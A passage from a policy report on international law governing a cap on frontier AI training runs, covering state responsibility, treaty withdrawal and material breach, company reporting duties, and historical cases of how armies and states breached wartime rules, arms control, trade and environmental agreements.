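The state is responsible for its army unit's conduct in every column. Even a promise to take reasonable steps covers that conduct, since the ICJ has held, in a case about genocide, that a duty to prevent something implies a duty not to do it. The state must end the breach and repair the damage, which might mean deleting the model. Until it does, the injured state may take countermeasures by suspending some of its own obligations. These must be proportionate and aim to bring the other state back into compliance, not to punish it. A government that deletes the model and gives access to the site would therefore leave little legal basis for countermeasures.

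The contractor is the hardest case. Training a model is probably not an exercise of governmental authority, although the argument that it is would be stronger if the law had delegated intelligence or targeting work to the company. If the army set a performance target and left the method to the contractor, under the Commission's commentary on Article 8 the state does not generally assume the risk that the contractor will carry out lawful instructions unlawfully. But if officers effectively controlled the training run, the state is responsible even if the contractor ignored a particular instruction.

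The private laboratory's run is not an act of the state unless the government controlled or adopted it. Tolerating the run is not enough, but it would normally breach a promise to take reasonable steps to prevent such runs. If a cap covers only the state's own acts, a government could therefore gain more freedom by moving a project from its army to a contractor, and then to a private laboratory. A guarantee covering everyone under the government's jurisdiction would remove that advantage.

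### When the commitment is only political

If the states had made only a political commitment, exceeding the cap would not in itself be a wrongful act, whoever ran the training. The other country could not claim reparation or take countermeasures. It could still take unfriendly but lawful steps, such as suspending talks or refusing to share research. If the model later caused serious damage abroad, a general duty of due diligence might apply, but a claim under that duty would concern the damage and the government's carelessness rather than the cap.

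Whether a promise is legally binding or only political depends on whether the government meant to be bound, and the form of words does not always settle this. An oral agreement can bind states, and in 1974 the ICJ held that France's public statements had bound it to stop atmospheric nuclear tests. The unwritten Shenzhen understanding gives little sign of an intent to be bound.

A written statement can be just as weak. On 21 September 2026, 22 leaders called for mandatory safety testing and asked UN members to explore an institution that could verify standards (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). The text is not binding, and the leaders of the United States and China did not sign it.

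ICT4Peace (2026), a foundation that works on technology and peace, proposes reserving binding rules for extreme risks that cross borders and for systems above a threshold of computation and capability, supplemented by a larger set of voluntary commitments. It compares this to the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed on shared standards for banks whose failure would endanger the whole financial system. Under this proposal, a private laboratory's largest training runs could fall under binding law while most of its work would not.

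### Withdrawal and material breach

A government can also leave a treaty lawfully. Under the general rules in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can withdraw as the treaty provides or with every party's consent. If the treaty has no withdrawal clause, a state can leave only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers how these rules would apply to a training cap agreed by NATO members and China. None of the arms control and environmental treaties Finke surveyed set out conditions for ending the whole treaty. Finke recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation works out when the cap can safely rise, with a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. A plain expiry date would be easier to verify, but developers who expected the cap to lapse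 could use the time to prepare for larger runs.

Finke suggests four months' notice of withdrawal. The worry is that a country outside the treaty buys enough chips to match the signatories and starts to build. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so with that notice the signatories could hope to stay ahead. But four months is also long enough for a large training run, so a laboratory that started one during the notice period could put its government in breach of a treaty it was about to leave lawfully.

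Only the government can give this notice. A company that ignores the cap does not withdraw its country from the treaty. If the government withdraws after discovering the run, it remains responsible for any breach it had already committed.

Article 62 of the Vienna Convention also lets a state leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change. Finke thinks an outsider gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the signatories might qualify. That seems doubtful, since the negotiators of a cap would almost certainly have discussed the danger. The ICJ also applies the rule strictly. In 1997 it refused to let Hungary use it to leave a treaty on building dams, although Hungary cited the end of communism and new environmental knowledge.

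Article 60 covers cases where a state stays in a treaty but breaks it. A material breach is an unjustified repudiation of the treaty or a violation of a provision essential to its purpose. In a two-party treaty, the other state may then suspend or end the treaty. In a treaty with many members, the others can suspend or end it by unanimous agreement, and a specially affected state can suspend it between itself and the offender. Any other member may suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every party's position, which makes this rule suitable for arms control. A state that wants to suspend or end the treaty must normally announce its intention first and allow three months for objections.

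A cap would almost certainly be an essential provision. Because the definition of a material breach depends on the importance of the provision, even a small overshoot by an obscure army unit could, read literally, qualify. But the state itself must have breached the treaty. If the treaty required only reasonable steps and the government had taken them, a private laboratory's training run above the cap would give the other party no right to suspend under Article 60, however dangerous the model was. Negotiators could avoid this by including a right to suspend whenever anyone exceeds the cap.

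### What governments can require companies to tell them

A government cannot supervise training it does not know about. No US federal law requires developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo. The White House Accord does not require companies to notify a regulator either. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required reports on training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but Trump revoked it in January 2025.

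The administration can also pressure companies in other ways. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make the US developer Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and that the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Both restrictions ended within weeks, after informal negotiations. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, by a former White House official, describes the government's voluntary testing programme as, in practice, a licensing system whose requirements nobody knows. These powers helped the government hold back finished models, but they do not give it regular reports on training runs.

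States have gone further. Tam, in *United States*, a summary of the new rules for frontier developers, lists three main laws:

- California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026.
- New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.
- Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028.

California's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and counts later fine-tuning toward the total, which makes it harder to stay under the threshold by splitting a run in two. But it doesn't require developers to report near misses, and it has no way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap elsewhere. Developers report to state agencies, which have no authority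 over how the US armed forces train a model.

Federal proposals would fill part of the gap. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the US advocacy group ARI, calls for companies to disclose confidentially each quarter how far they have automated their AI research, and to report important changes within four business days. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that compulsory incident reporting could attract large majorities in both parties after the November 2026 elections. Overriding a presidential veto would still take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House.

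The Chinese government has more power over its companies, but it divides AI oversight among several agencies. Delo lists the cyberspace administration, the industry and science ministries and the national planning commission among them, and no single body is in charge of AI safety. Some agencies lack technical staff, while many of the best experts work at institutes that cannot demand access to a company's models or logs. China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public, so they do not cover a model that a company trains and uses only internally. The armed forces answer to the Central Military Commission rather than to these civilian agencies.

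The EU comes closest to a reporting duty based on computation. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the training of its general-purpose model passes 10²⁵ operations, or after it learns that the training will. But the AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them, including private contractors. The Act still covers systems that also have civilian uses.

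Outside the EU, Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty on developers to evaluate their models in any of the jurisdictions they mapped, which did not include the United States or China. A company that moved a run to a data centre in one of the mapped countries outside the EU might therefore face few questions from the local government.

### Proposals for new international law

Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, argue that technology executives' warnings demand urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. That urgency is hard to reconcile with how slowly international law usually develops. The International Law Commission took up state responsibility in the 1950s and finished its Articles on the subject in 2001. *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (2026) treats it as an open question whether international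 law should govern AI at all.

Martin and Kelly argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026) that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. They add in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) that governments can constrain development and deployment in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audit.

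In July, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) rejected AI arms control entirely in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*. They stress that the United States and China are investing so heavily in AI because it could greatly amplify a state's power. A government that expects a decisive advantage from winning the race may not see restraint as rational.

The case for mutual restraint is also about governments, and a private laboratory may still gain from breaching a cap that both governments want to keep. Reporting and independent audits would help because they apply to companies directly. It is less certain that they would cover military work. The EU's defence exclusion suggests that governments willing to regulate companies may still exempt their armed forces, even though a state is most clearly responsible for a breach when an army unit commits it.

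## Studies of how armed forces kept wartime rules and ceasefires

For more than a century, armies have carried out their governments' promises to other governments, often far from the officials who signed them. The laws of war are treaties on how states may fight, and soldiers, pilots and ships' captains have to follow many of the rules their governments accept.

The political scientist James Morrow studied this record statistically. He published results in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007) and wrote a fuller draft, *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (2009). The draft's figures may differ slightly from those in the book it became, *Order within Anarchy* (2014).

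### What Morrow counted

*Compliance with the Laws of War* (Morrow and Jo, 2006) describes a data set covering wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. Each case records how one state treated one enemy on one issue during one war, such as France's treatment of German prisoners in the First World War. The nine issues are chemical and biological weapons, prisoners, civilians, the wounded, aerial bombing, conduct at sea, ceasefires, cultural property and declarations of war.

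Researchers searched histories and press reports for violations, then scored each case from 1 to 4 on both the severity and the frequency of the violations. Morrow multiplied the two scores and grouped the results into four levels. He had evidence for 947 cases, excluding declarations of war, which he analysed separately. States complied fully in 41 per cent of these cases. Compliance was high in 32 per cent, a level that allows for a few major violations, and low in 21 per cent. In the remaining 6 per cent, states committed major violations so often that they were in effect ignoring the rule.

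### Treaties, democracies and retaliation

In simple counts, states that had ratified the relevant treaty complied fully about as often (41 per cent of cases) as states that had not (40 per cent). Morrow used ordered probit, a form of regression for ranked categories, to separate the effects of the treaty, the issue, the type of government and the enemy's conduct. It places each case on an underlying scale of non-compliance, on which the two middle levels are each about 1.3 to 1.5 points wide.

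Among states that had not ratified, democracies scored 0.67 points worse than non-democracies. Democracies that had ratified, but whose enemy had not, scored 0.50 points better than those same non-democracies, and so nearly 1.2 points better than democracies that had not ratified. Among non-democracies, the difference between states that had ratified and those that had not was only 0.01 points. Bombing explains part of this result, because no treaty on it ever came into force and democracies carried out most of the large campaigns. Without the bombing cases, the record of democracies that had not ratified improves by about a third.

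Each side's conduct followed the other's more closely when both had ratified. For each level by which an enemy's clear and deliberate violations worsened, a state's own score rose by 0.77 points with joint ratification and 0.47 without it. A simple regression exaggerates this link because each side's conduct affects the other's, so Morrow also used instrumental variables, a method that replaces the enemy's actual conduct with a prediction from other factors. States still matched their enemies' conduct in this analysis, about twice as strongly under joint ratification. After one side's first violation, the other had roughly a five-in-six chance of committing its own within five days, although the timing alone does not prove retaliation.

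These results do not show how much a treaty changes a state's behavior. Morrow suggests that governments planning to break a rule avoid ratifying it, which is close to the selection problem that Downs and colleagues raised about treaties in general. Posner, reviewing the book in *James Morrow, Order Within Anarchy*, takes it to show that governments follow the law when it serves their interest. Another reviewer, Chilton, points out in *Gaming the Laws of War* that Germany had ratified the treaties on prisoners but treated prisoners very differently on its western and eastern fronts in the Second World War. Since the same army fought on both fronts, weak control over soldiers cannot be the main explanation.

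### Centrally held weapons and conduct in the field

If local units cause many of the breaches, compliance should be worst for rules that one person can break alone. A soldier cannot use poison gas unless his commanders supply it, but anyone with a rifle can shoot a prisoner. Morrow places conduct at sea, bombing and ceasefires between these two cases, because it is usually officers who have the opportunity to break those rules.

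In the table, a negative effect means better compliance than with the rules on treating the wounded. A pair is two states at war with each other.

| Issue | Who can usually break the rule | Effect on non-compliance | Pairs | Pairs with no violation by either side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Units that the command supplies | −1.02 | 102 | 79 (77%) |
| Ceasefires | Local commanders | −0.44 | 34 | 13 (38%) |
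| Conduct at sea | Ships' captains | −0.21 | 50 | 12 (24%) |
| Bombing | Pilots | −0.16 | 80 | 20 (25%) |
| Cultural property | Individual soldiers | −0.01 | 33 | 1 (3%) |
| The wounded | Individual soldiers | 0 | 59 | 2 (3%) |
| Prisoners | Individual soldiers | +0.30 | 85 | 6 (7%) |
| Civilians | Individual soldiers | +0.48 | 90 | 2 (2%) |

Compliance scores for the rules on chemical weapons and the rules on civilians differ by about 1.5 points, or roughly one full level. No other factor in Morrow's analysis had a larger effect. The small differences in the middle of the table are less reliable, and those for bombing and conduct at sea could be due to chance.

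The last column exaggerates the contrast because of how the researchers handled missing evidence. They assumed some violations when they found nothing about a state's treatment of civilians, prisoners or the wounded, since even well-disciplined armies commit a few. They assumed a state had used no chemical weapons if specialist histories did not mention it doing so. Poor documentation therefore makes a state's record on prisoners look worse and its record on gas look better. Morrow left out pairs in which both sides' scores were assumed. He also ran the regression without any of the assumed violations, and the gap stayed at about 1.5 points, but that version still seems to treat no report of gas as no use. That assumption is reasonable, because other researchers have investigated allegations of gas attacks extensively, whereas the killing of a few prisoners may leave no record.

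The issues also differ in ways unrelated to who controls the weapon. An army's use of gas is usually easy to detect, and the victim can often retaliate in kind, while civilians can seldom retaliate against soldiers. With only eight issues to compare, the statistics cannot separate the effects of these differences from the effect of central control.

Central control also did little to limit violations once both sides had started. Morrow added the two sides' levels together, giving a scale from 2 (both complied fully) to 8 (both ignored the rule). In the nine pairs where both sides broke the rules on chemical and biological weapons, the average was 5.89, the worst for any issue. The average for civilians, counted the same way, was 5.39. Nine pairs are too few for a firm conclusion, but the First World War shows how such a rule can fail. Germany claimed that its chlorine attack at Ypres in April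 1915 was legal because the treaty banned projectiles that spread gas, and German troops had released the gas from cylinders. Germany and the Western Allies later used gas shells, which clearly broke the rule. France's first violations were minor and decentralised, but from the Battle of Verdun in 1916 its use of gas was more intense and centrally directed.

### Who decided on the violations

The researchers also scored how involved political and military leaders were. Morrow classed a violation as individual if the state punished it, or if it went against state policy but went unpunished. He classed it as a state violation if leaders had probably or certainly decided on it. State violations match what this report calls ordered breaches, but individual violations include both unauthorised and tolerated breaches.

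The individual and state violations each account for 281 cases. Compliance was still high in 67 per cent of the individual cases, compared with 42 per cent of the state cases. A state in effect ignored the rule in 61 cases, of which 57 were state violations and four were individual. Soldiers' freedom to act may explain why some rules were broken so often, but governments were responsible for nearly all of the worst records.

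Enemies retaliated about as strongly against violations by individual soldiers as against violations that were state policy. Morrow suggests that retaliation may persuade a government to discipline its soldiers, but is less likely to sway a government that has already chosen to break the rule. Discipline can also fail, because armies rely on soldiers to report their comrades, and commanders may prefer not to know about violations.

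It can be hard to say who decided on a violation. On 15 August 1945, after the Japanese emperor had announced the surrender, officers in Fukuoka beheaded 17 captured American airmen. The officers acted locally, but they were applying a 1942 Japanese law that allowed the death penalty for airmen who had bombed Japan. A single score for Japan's treatment of American prisoners throughout the war cannot reflect both the local decision and the national law behind it. The scores also depend on surviving evidence, so if leaders hid their orders well, the resulting violations may have been classed as individual acts.

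### Military culture in the Second World War

A government's decision to break a rule may depend heavily on the armed service that would carry it out. In *Cooperation under Fire* (1995), the political scientist Jeffrey Legro compared submarine warfare, strategic bombing and chemical weapons in the Second World War. Governments had tried to restrict all three before 1939. Legro asked whether their wartime conduct followed the strength of the international rules, each state's strategic interest or the organisational culture of its armed forces, meaning their shared beliefs about the right way to fight. He worked out each service's culture from evidence such as its plans, regulations and exercises, and judged a rule's strength by how specific, long-lasting and widely accepted it was.

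The strength of a rule did not reliably predict whether countries would keep it. The rules on submarines were very specific, and in 1936 Germany had agreed that submarines must not sink merchant ships before getting passengers and crew to safety. Germany still abandoned the rules early in the war. Its navy saw submarines as a weapon against trade, while the British navy was built around battleships, used submarines mainly against warships and kept to the rules for longer. Britain's air force believed in bombing the enemy's homeland, while Germany's concentrated more on supporting armies. Gas did not fit either army's preferred way of fighting, and neither country used it on the battlefield. Legro concluded that culture explained the overall pattern best.

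Strategic interest is hard to rule out as an explanation, though. Britain depended on imports by sea, so it had good reason to want the submarine rules kept, whatever its admirals believed. Legro's comparison also covers only a few states in one war, and knowing how a navy fought may influence how a researcher interprets its earlier plans.

Most of the breaches Legro examined were ordered, often after a service had pressed for them, but the first of the submarine war was probably unauthorised. On 3 September 1939 the commander of the German submarine U-30 sank the British liner Athenia, killing more than 100 people. He had orders to leave passenger ships alone, but apparently mistook the liner for an armed merchant cruiser. Germany denied responsibility and the submarine's log was falsified, while Britain concluded that unrestricted submarine warfare had begun. Morrow dates Germany's first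 violation at sea to the same day, so a commander's mistake can enter the data as the start of a national policy. Morrow also lists this violation among those that gave the violating state a strategic advantage.

### Ceasefire violations between India and Pakistan

In November 2003 India and Pakistan agreed to stop firing across the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir between them, but they did not put detailed terms in writing. Happymon Jacob, an Indian scholar of international relations, studied the violations that followed in his book *Line on Fire*, using official and press reports from both countries and interviews with officers from both armies. He concluded that the firing often began with local disputes, such as one army building a bunker too close to the line, or with a commander's temperament or a newly arrived unit testing its opponents. He also concluded that senior commanders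 and politicians had not generally planned or approved it.

The rival view is that leaders in the two capitals set the level of firing. India has long accused the Pakistani army of firing to cover militants as they cross the line, and violations have tended to rise when relations worsen. Events in 2021 also support this view. India had counted more than 5,000 Pakistani violations in 2020, but the firing almost stopped after the two armies' heads of military operations agreed in February 2021 to observe the ceasefire strictly. If senior officers could stop nearly all the firing so quickly, they had probably been tolerating much of it before, even where local units had started it.

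Counts of ceasefire violations by India and Pakistan are weak evidence, because each government mainly counts the other's violations. Pakistan, for example, counted about 3,000 Indian violations in 2020. A single shot and a night of shelling may also each be recorded as one violation. Officers who say local units decided to fire may be right, but they also have a reason to protect their superiors.

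### Which military AI commitments are similar

A limit on very large military AI training runs resembles the ban on chemical weapons if the defence ministry controls the chips, because a command could seldom get enough chips and electricity to exceed it without approval from above. A promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons is similar, to the extent that using the weapons requires central authorisation.

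A rule that a person must check every target, or a rule against switching off a system's safety settings, is closer to the rules on prisoners. Many people could break it on any day, often under pressure, and their colleagues might be the only witnesses. The Shenzhen understanding could resemble either kind of rule, depending on which military decisions count as major.

An AI system can also move from one group to the other. Once a unit has received a model's files, it may be able to copy, alter and use them without asking its commanders again, whereas it would have to ask them for more gas shells after firing the ones it had. The comparison with chemical weapons is weaker for companies than for armies, because a company that already has 30,000 chips needs no new supplies to continue a training run past a cap.

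The chemical weapons record suggests that local units would seldom breach a cap on their own where the ministry controls the chips. If a breach occurred, the government would more likely have ordered or tolerated it, so tighter discipline within the army would do little to prevent it.

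## Past breaches of arms control, trade and environmental agreements

Unlike armies at war, which keep or break rules in front of an enemy, a laboratory that broke a limit on AI training would probably do so in secret, and the breach could stay hidden for years. Seven past breaches of arms control, trade and environmental commitments give some idea of who is responsible in such cases, how breaches are discovered and what governments do next. The Soviet government planned or sustained two of them. In four others, officials or executives blamed people below them. The seventh was at first attributed to a disobedient American general, but recordings published 35 years later suggested that the president was also responsible.

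### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed it in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975. It did not provide for inspections. A state that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

When the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, it was starting a massive expansion of its biological weapons work, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012). Much of this work ran through Biopreparat, an agency that officially developed medicines and vaccines. In his memoir *Biohazard*, Ken Alibek, the agency's former deputy head, describes more than forty sites in Russia and Kazakhstan. He lists the defence, agriculture and health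 ministries, the security service (KGB) and the Communist Party's Central Committee among the bodies involved. A defector's memoir may exaggerate, but only the central government could have paid for and staffed a programme of that size, so the breach was ordered from above.

An early warning came in April 1979, when anthrax killed at least 64 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. Spores had escaped from a military plant, but the Soviet government blamed infected meat, and the United States could not prove otherwise. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed a programme ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated. Chas (2022) credits Pasechnik and Alibek, who defected in 1992, with revealing the programme's full extent.

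The American and British governments raised Pasechnik's evidence privately with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in 1990, but Soviet officials kept denying that the programme existed. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted it in 1992 and ordered an end to it that April. In September Russia agreed with the United States and Britain on visits to suspect sites, but the visits stopped within a few years without establishing what remained of the programme. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote a history of the programme, conclude that officials did not obey Yeltsin's order. If they are right, a breach ordered by the Soviet government continued without authorisation under the Russian government, with many of the same people working in the same buildings.

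### Soviet whaling

The 1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling allowed its members to limit catches and protect whole species. The Soviet Union joined, but in 1948 its fleets began to hunt far beyond the limits. In *Soviet illegal whaling*, Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell (2011) compared the official returns with the real catches. Over 40 years in the Antarctic, the Soviet Union killed at least 338,336 whales but reported 185,778, omitting about 45 per cent of the catch. They estimate the illegal catch worldwide at roughly 180,000 whales. In *A Whale of a Deception*, Clapham and Ivashchenko describe a fleet that searched the sea between Oman and India for two weeks in November 1966 and caught almost all its whales illegally.

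The Soviet fisheries ministry knew about the illegal whaling, because the fleets secretly sent it their true figures while false ones went to the international statistics office. *Too much is never enough* (Ivashchenko and Clapham, 2014) traces the campaign's economic origins using formerly secret industry reports and interviews with whalers. Planners set targets for gross output, crews earned bonuses for beating them, and a good season led to a higher target for the next. There was little demand for much of what the fleets produced, which is why Pacific Standard's *The Most Senseless Environmental Crime of the 20th Century* finds the slaughter harder to explain than ordinary poaching.

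Some Soviet scientists objected. In *The Truth About Soviet Whaling*, the biologist Alfred Berzin recalls condemning the hunt in reports that officials then stamped secret. International observers sailed with the factory fleets from 1972, but illegal catches continued. In November 1993, Alexey Yablokov, a biologist who advised Yeltsin, revealed the campaign at a marine mammal conference, as Ivashchenko and colleagues recount. By then the Soviet Union no longer existed, and nobody faced a penalty. Scientists had been using the false catch records to estimate how many whales were left. They corrected the records, but several populations had already crashed.

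The targets gave every captain a reason to break the rules, so no official in Moscow had to order each illegal kill. Under the earlier condition for when a unit breaches, Moscow had raised the unit's gain from breaching and removed its expected penalty. A government could do the same with AI by signing an agreement to cap training and then tying a laboratory's funding to matching the best foreign model.

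### The CIA's shellfish toxin

President Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969 and ordered the destruction of US stocks. On 14 February 1970 he extended the order to toxins, the poisons that living organisms produce, except for amounts needed for defensive research. At the time, the army's laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland held a stock of shellfish toxin for the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA).

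That month a CIA branch chief moved the toxin to a storeroom in Washington. The Church Committee's *Unauthorized Storage of Toxic Agents* (1976), the record of a US Senate investigation, contains the fullest account. William Colby, the CIA's director in 1975, testified that the branch chief decided this himself after talking to the officer in charge of the project. The branch chief thought it senseless to destroy something so costly and difficult to make. He and the project officer both said they had told nobody above them. The storeroom held about 11 grams of the toxin, which another CIA official estimated could kill at least 14,000 people if they swallowed it.

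It is less certain how clearly the order had reached them. Richard Helms, the CIA director in 1970, and his deputy Thomas Karamessines recalled giving clear instructions to destroy the stock. The Church Committee found no written order inside the CIA. Nathan Gordon, the chemist who had kept the toxin, told the committee that nobody had ordered him to search out and destroy such material. The committee's counsel cited testimony by Helms that the memorandum containing the president's decision was too secret to show to the CIA employees who worked on biological weapons. A draft memorandum to Helms, dated 16 February 1970, included the option of moving the stock to a private laboratory in Baltimore, but Karamessines never signed it and Helms reportedly never saw it.

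The evidence fits an unauthorised breach that poor management made easy. Even if everyone is honest, an order is likely to fail if it is too secret to show to the staff who must carry it out. A classified AI agreement could cause the same problem for a military laboratory.

The toxin went undetected for five years. Colby had told staff since 1973 to report questionable past activities, and in April 1975 an officer who had not been directly involved in the project drew attention to the work at Fort Detrick. A search found the toxin on 20 May. The CIA told the White House and Congress, and the Senate held public hearings in September. Colby promised closer supervision and offered to give the toxin to medical researchers.

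Keeping the toxin clearly breached the president's order, but it probably did not yet breach the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention had been in force for only two months when the CIA found the toxin, and it gave states nine months to destroy their stocks. The case is therefore better evidence about how orders are passed down in a secretive agency than about whether treaties hold.

### Uranium enrichment in South Korea

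Since 1975, South Korea's safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has required the country to report its nuclear material and how it uses it. In early 2000, about 14 scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, a government-affiliated body, used lasers to enrich uranium without reporting the work. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) reports that the experiments produced about 200 milligrams of uranium, enriched to 10.2 per cent on average and up to 77 per cent. At that average, the product contained about 20 milligrams of uranium-235. The IAEA's benchmark for a first bomb from highly enriched uranium is 25 kilograms, more than a million times as much.

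South Korea said that only the research institute's president had authorised the experiments. The Nautilus Institute's *South Korea’s Nuclear Mis-Adventures* reports that the research institute did not tell the science ministry about them until late June 2004. At a press briefing reported by VOA, the South Korean delegate Cho Chang-bom blamed a small group of ambitious scientists. Some diplomats at the IAEA were less forgiving and told The Independent that the scientists were government employees at a government-run site.

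The South Korean government had missed at least two chances to find out. The IAEA asked to visit the laser centre in December 2002 and April 2003, and South Korea refused both times. It allowed a visit in March 2004 but no environmental samples, and still maintained that the laser programme used no nuclear material. Officials may have believed what the institute told them. But by turning inspectors away without checking for itself, the government at the least chose not to look, which brings the later years of this case closer to a tolerated breach.

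The disclosure came on 23 August 2004, six months after an additional protocol requiring a much fuller declaration took effect. By then the IAEA had uncovered an older experiment through its own sampling. Its 1997 samples from a research reactor site in Seoul contained two uranium particles with traces of plutonium. South Korea did not acknowledge any plutonium work when the IAEA raised the matter in 1999. After further samples confirmed the finding, it admitted in March 2004 that scientists had separated a small amount of plutonium in 1982. While the scientists were dissolving the fuel, South Korea's official inventory listed it as still inside the reactor.

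South Korea then let inspectors interview scientists, take samples and seal the dismantled equipment. On 26 November the agency's board called the failures a serious concern, but noted that the quantities were small and welcomed the corrective steps (IAEA, 2004). The board did not refer the case to the UN Security Council. South Korea also moved its national nuclear control body out of the research institute, where its staff had been checking their own employer.

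### The Toshiba and Kongsberg sales

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM). COCOM was informal and could not enforce its rules, so each member had to apply them through its own laws. In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company in which Toshiba Corporation held 50.8 per cent, agreed to sell the Soviet Union four machines for cutting ship propellers. Smoother propellers would make submarines quieter and harder to track.

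King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) describes how two companies obtained export licences by misdescribing their equipment. Toshiba Machine's nine-axis machines could move a tool in nine controlled ways, while the rules banned sales of any machine with more than two independent axes. The company told Japan's trade ministry that it was exporting a simpler model. Kongsberg, a state-owned Norwegian arms manufacturer, supplied the computer controls and told the Norwegian government that they were for less capable equipment. The first four machines sold for $17.4 million, and Toshiba Machine sold four more, with five axes, in 1983. Governments that license exports of AI chips also rely on what the seller tells them about the buyer.

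Both governments had approved the exports on false information and so had not authorised the breach, but it was ordered within Toshiba Machine. Lawyers hired by Toshiba told The Christian Science Monitor that the sales had approval "at the highest level" of the subsidiary. The parent company said it knew nothing until after the police raids, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*. King's College London notes that investigators disputed Toshiba's claim that few employees knew, and that Kongsberg's links to the Norwegian state made investigators reluctant to look further.

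There are two accounts of how the deal was discovered. In one, an employee of a Japanese trading company involved in the deal reported it to COCOM. In the other, the US Defense Department noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter and traced the change to the deal. Both may be true. COCOM received the tip in late 1985 and passed it to the Japanese government, which questioned Toshiba Machine and accepted its denial. The affair became public only in 1987. According to Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise*, the law firm's report describes burned records and managers who silenced internal critics.

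The penalties were heavy compared with those in the other cases. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, at an estimated cost of more than $100 million, and a court convicted the company and two executives in March 1988. Two senior executives of the parent company resigned. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company. Members of the US Congress wanted to ban all Toshiba products for two to five years, the Los Angeles Times (1987) reported, but Congress settled on narrower three-year sanctions in 1988. US officials noted in a briefing paper (CIA archive, 1987) that Japan and Norway had lacked adequate penalties and had since strengthened their laws.

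Despite this, the Soviet Union kept the machines. Estimates of the damage to the US Navy ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion, which shows how hard it was to measure. The sales were part of a wider pattern. Norwegian police found that French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*.

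### CFC-11 from eastern China

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. One of them, CFC-11, was widely used to make insulating foam. Developing countries, including China, had to end CFC-11 production by 2010, apart from minor exemptions. The protocol requires each state to keep production on its territory within the limit, so a government is responsible even for secret factories it does not own.

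Monitoring stations far from industry track CFC-11 in the atmosphere. Its concentration should have kept falling at a steady or faster rate as old foam and refrigerators released what they still held. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that global emissions were about 13,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2016 than in 2002–2012, give or take 5,000 tonnes. The gap between the northern and southern hemispheres had also widened, which suggested a source in the north. Leaks from old products could not easily explain the rise, so somebody was probably making CFC-11 again.

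In 2019, Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced much of the global rise in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China. They used stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma, which record spikes when the wind carries polluted air from the mainland. Using weather models to trace the pollution back to its source, they found that emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 (±3,000) tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. The increase came mainly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei and accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. The origin of the rest is unknown, partly because much of the world had no station close enough to detect it.

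These measurements located the emissions but could not identify the factories or show what officials knew. In July 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that foam companies in several provinces had admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. Some said they were warned before inspections, which suggests that local officials tolerated the practice. There is no good public evidence that the central government ordered or approved it.

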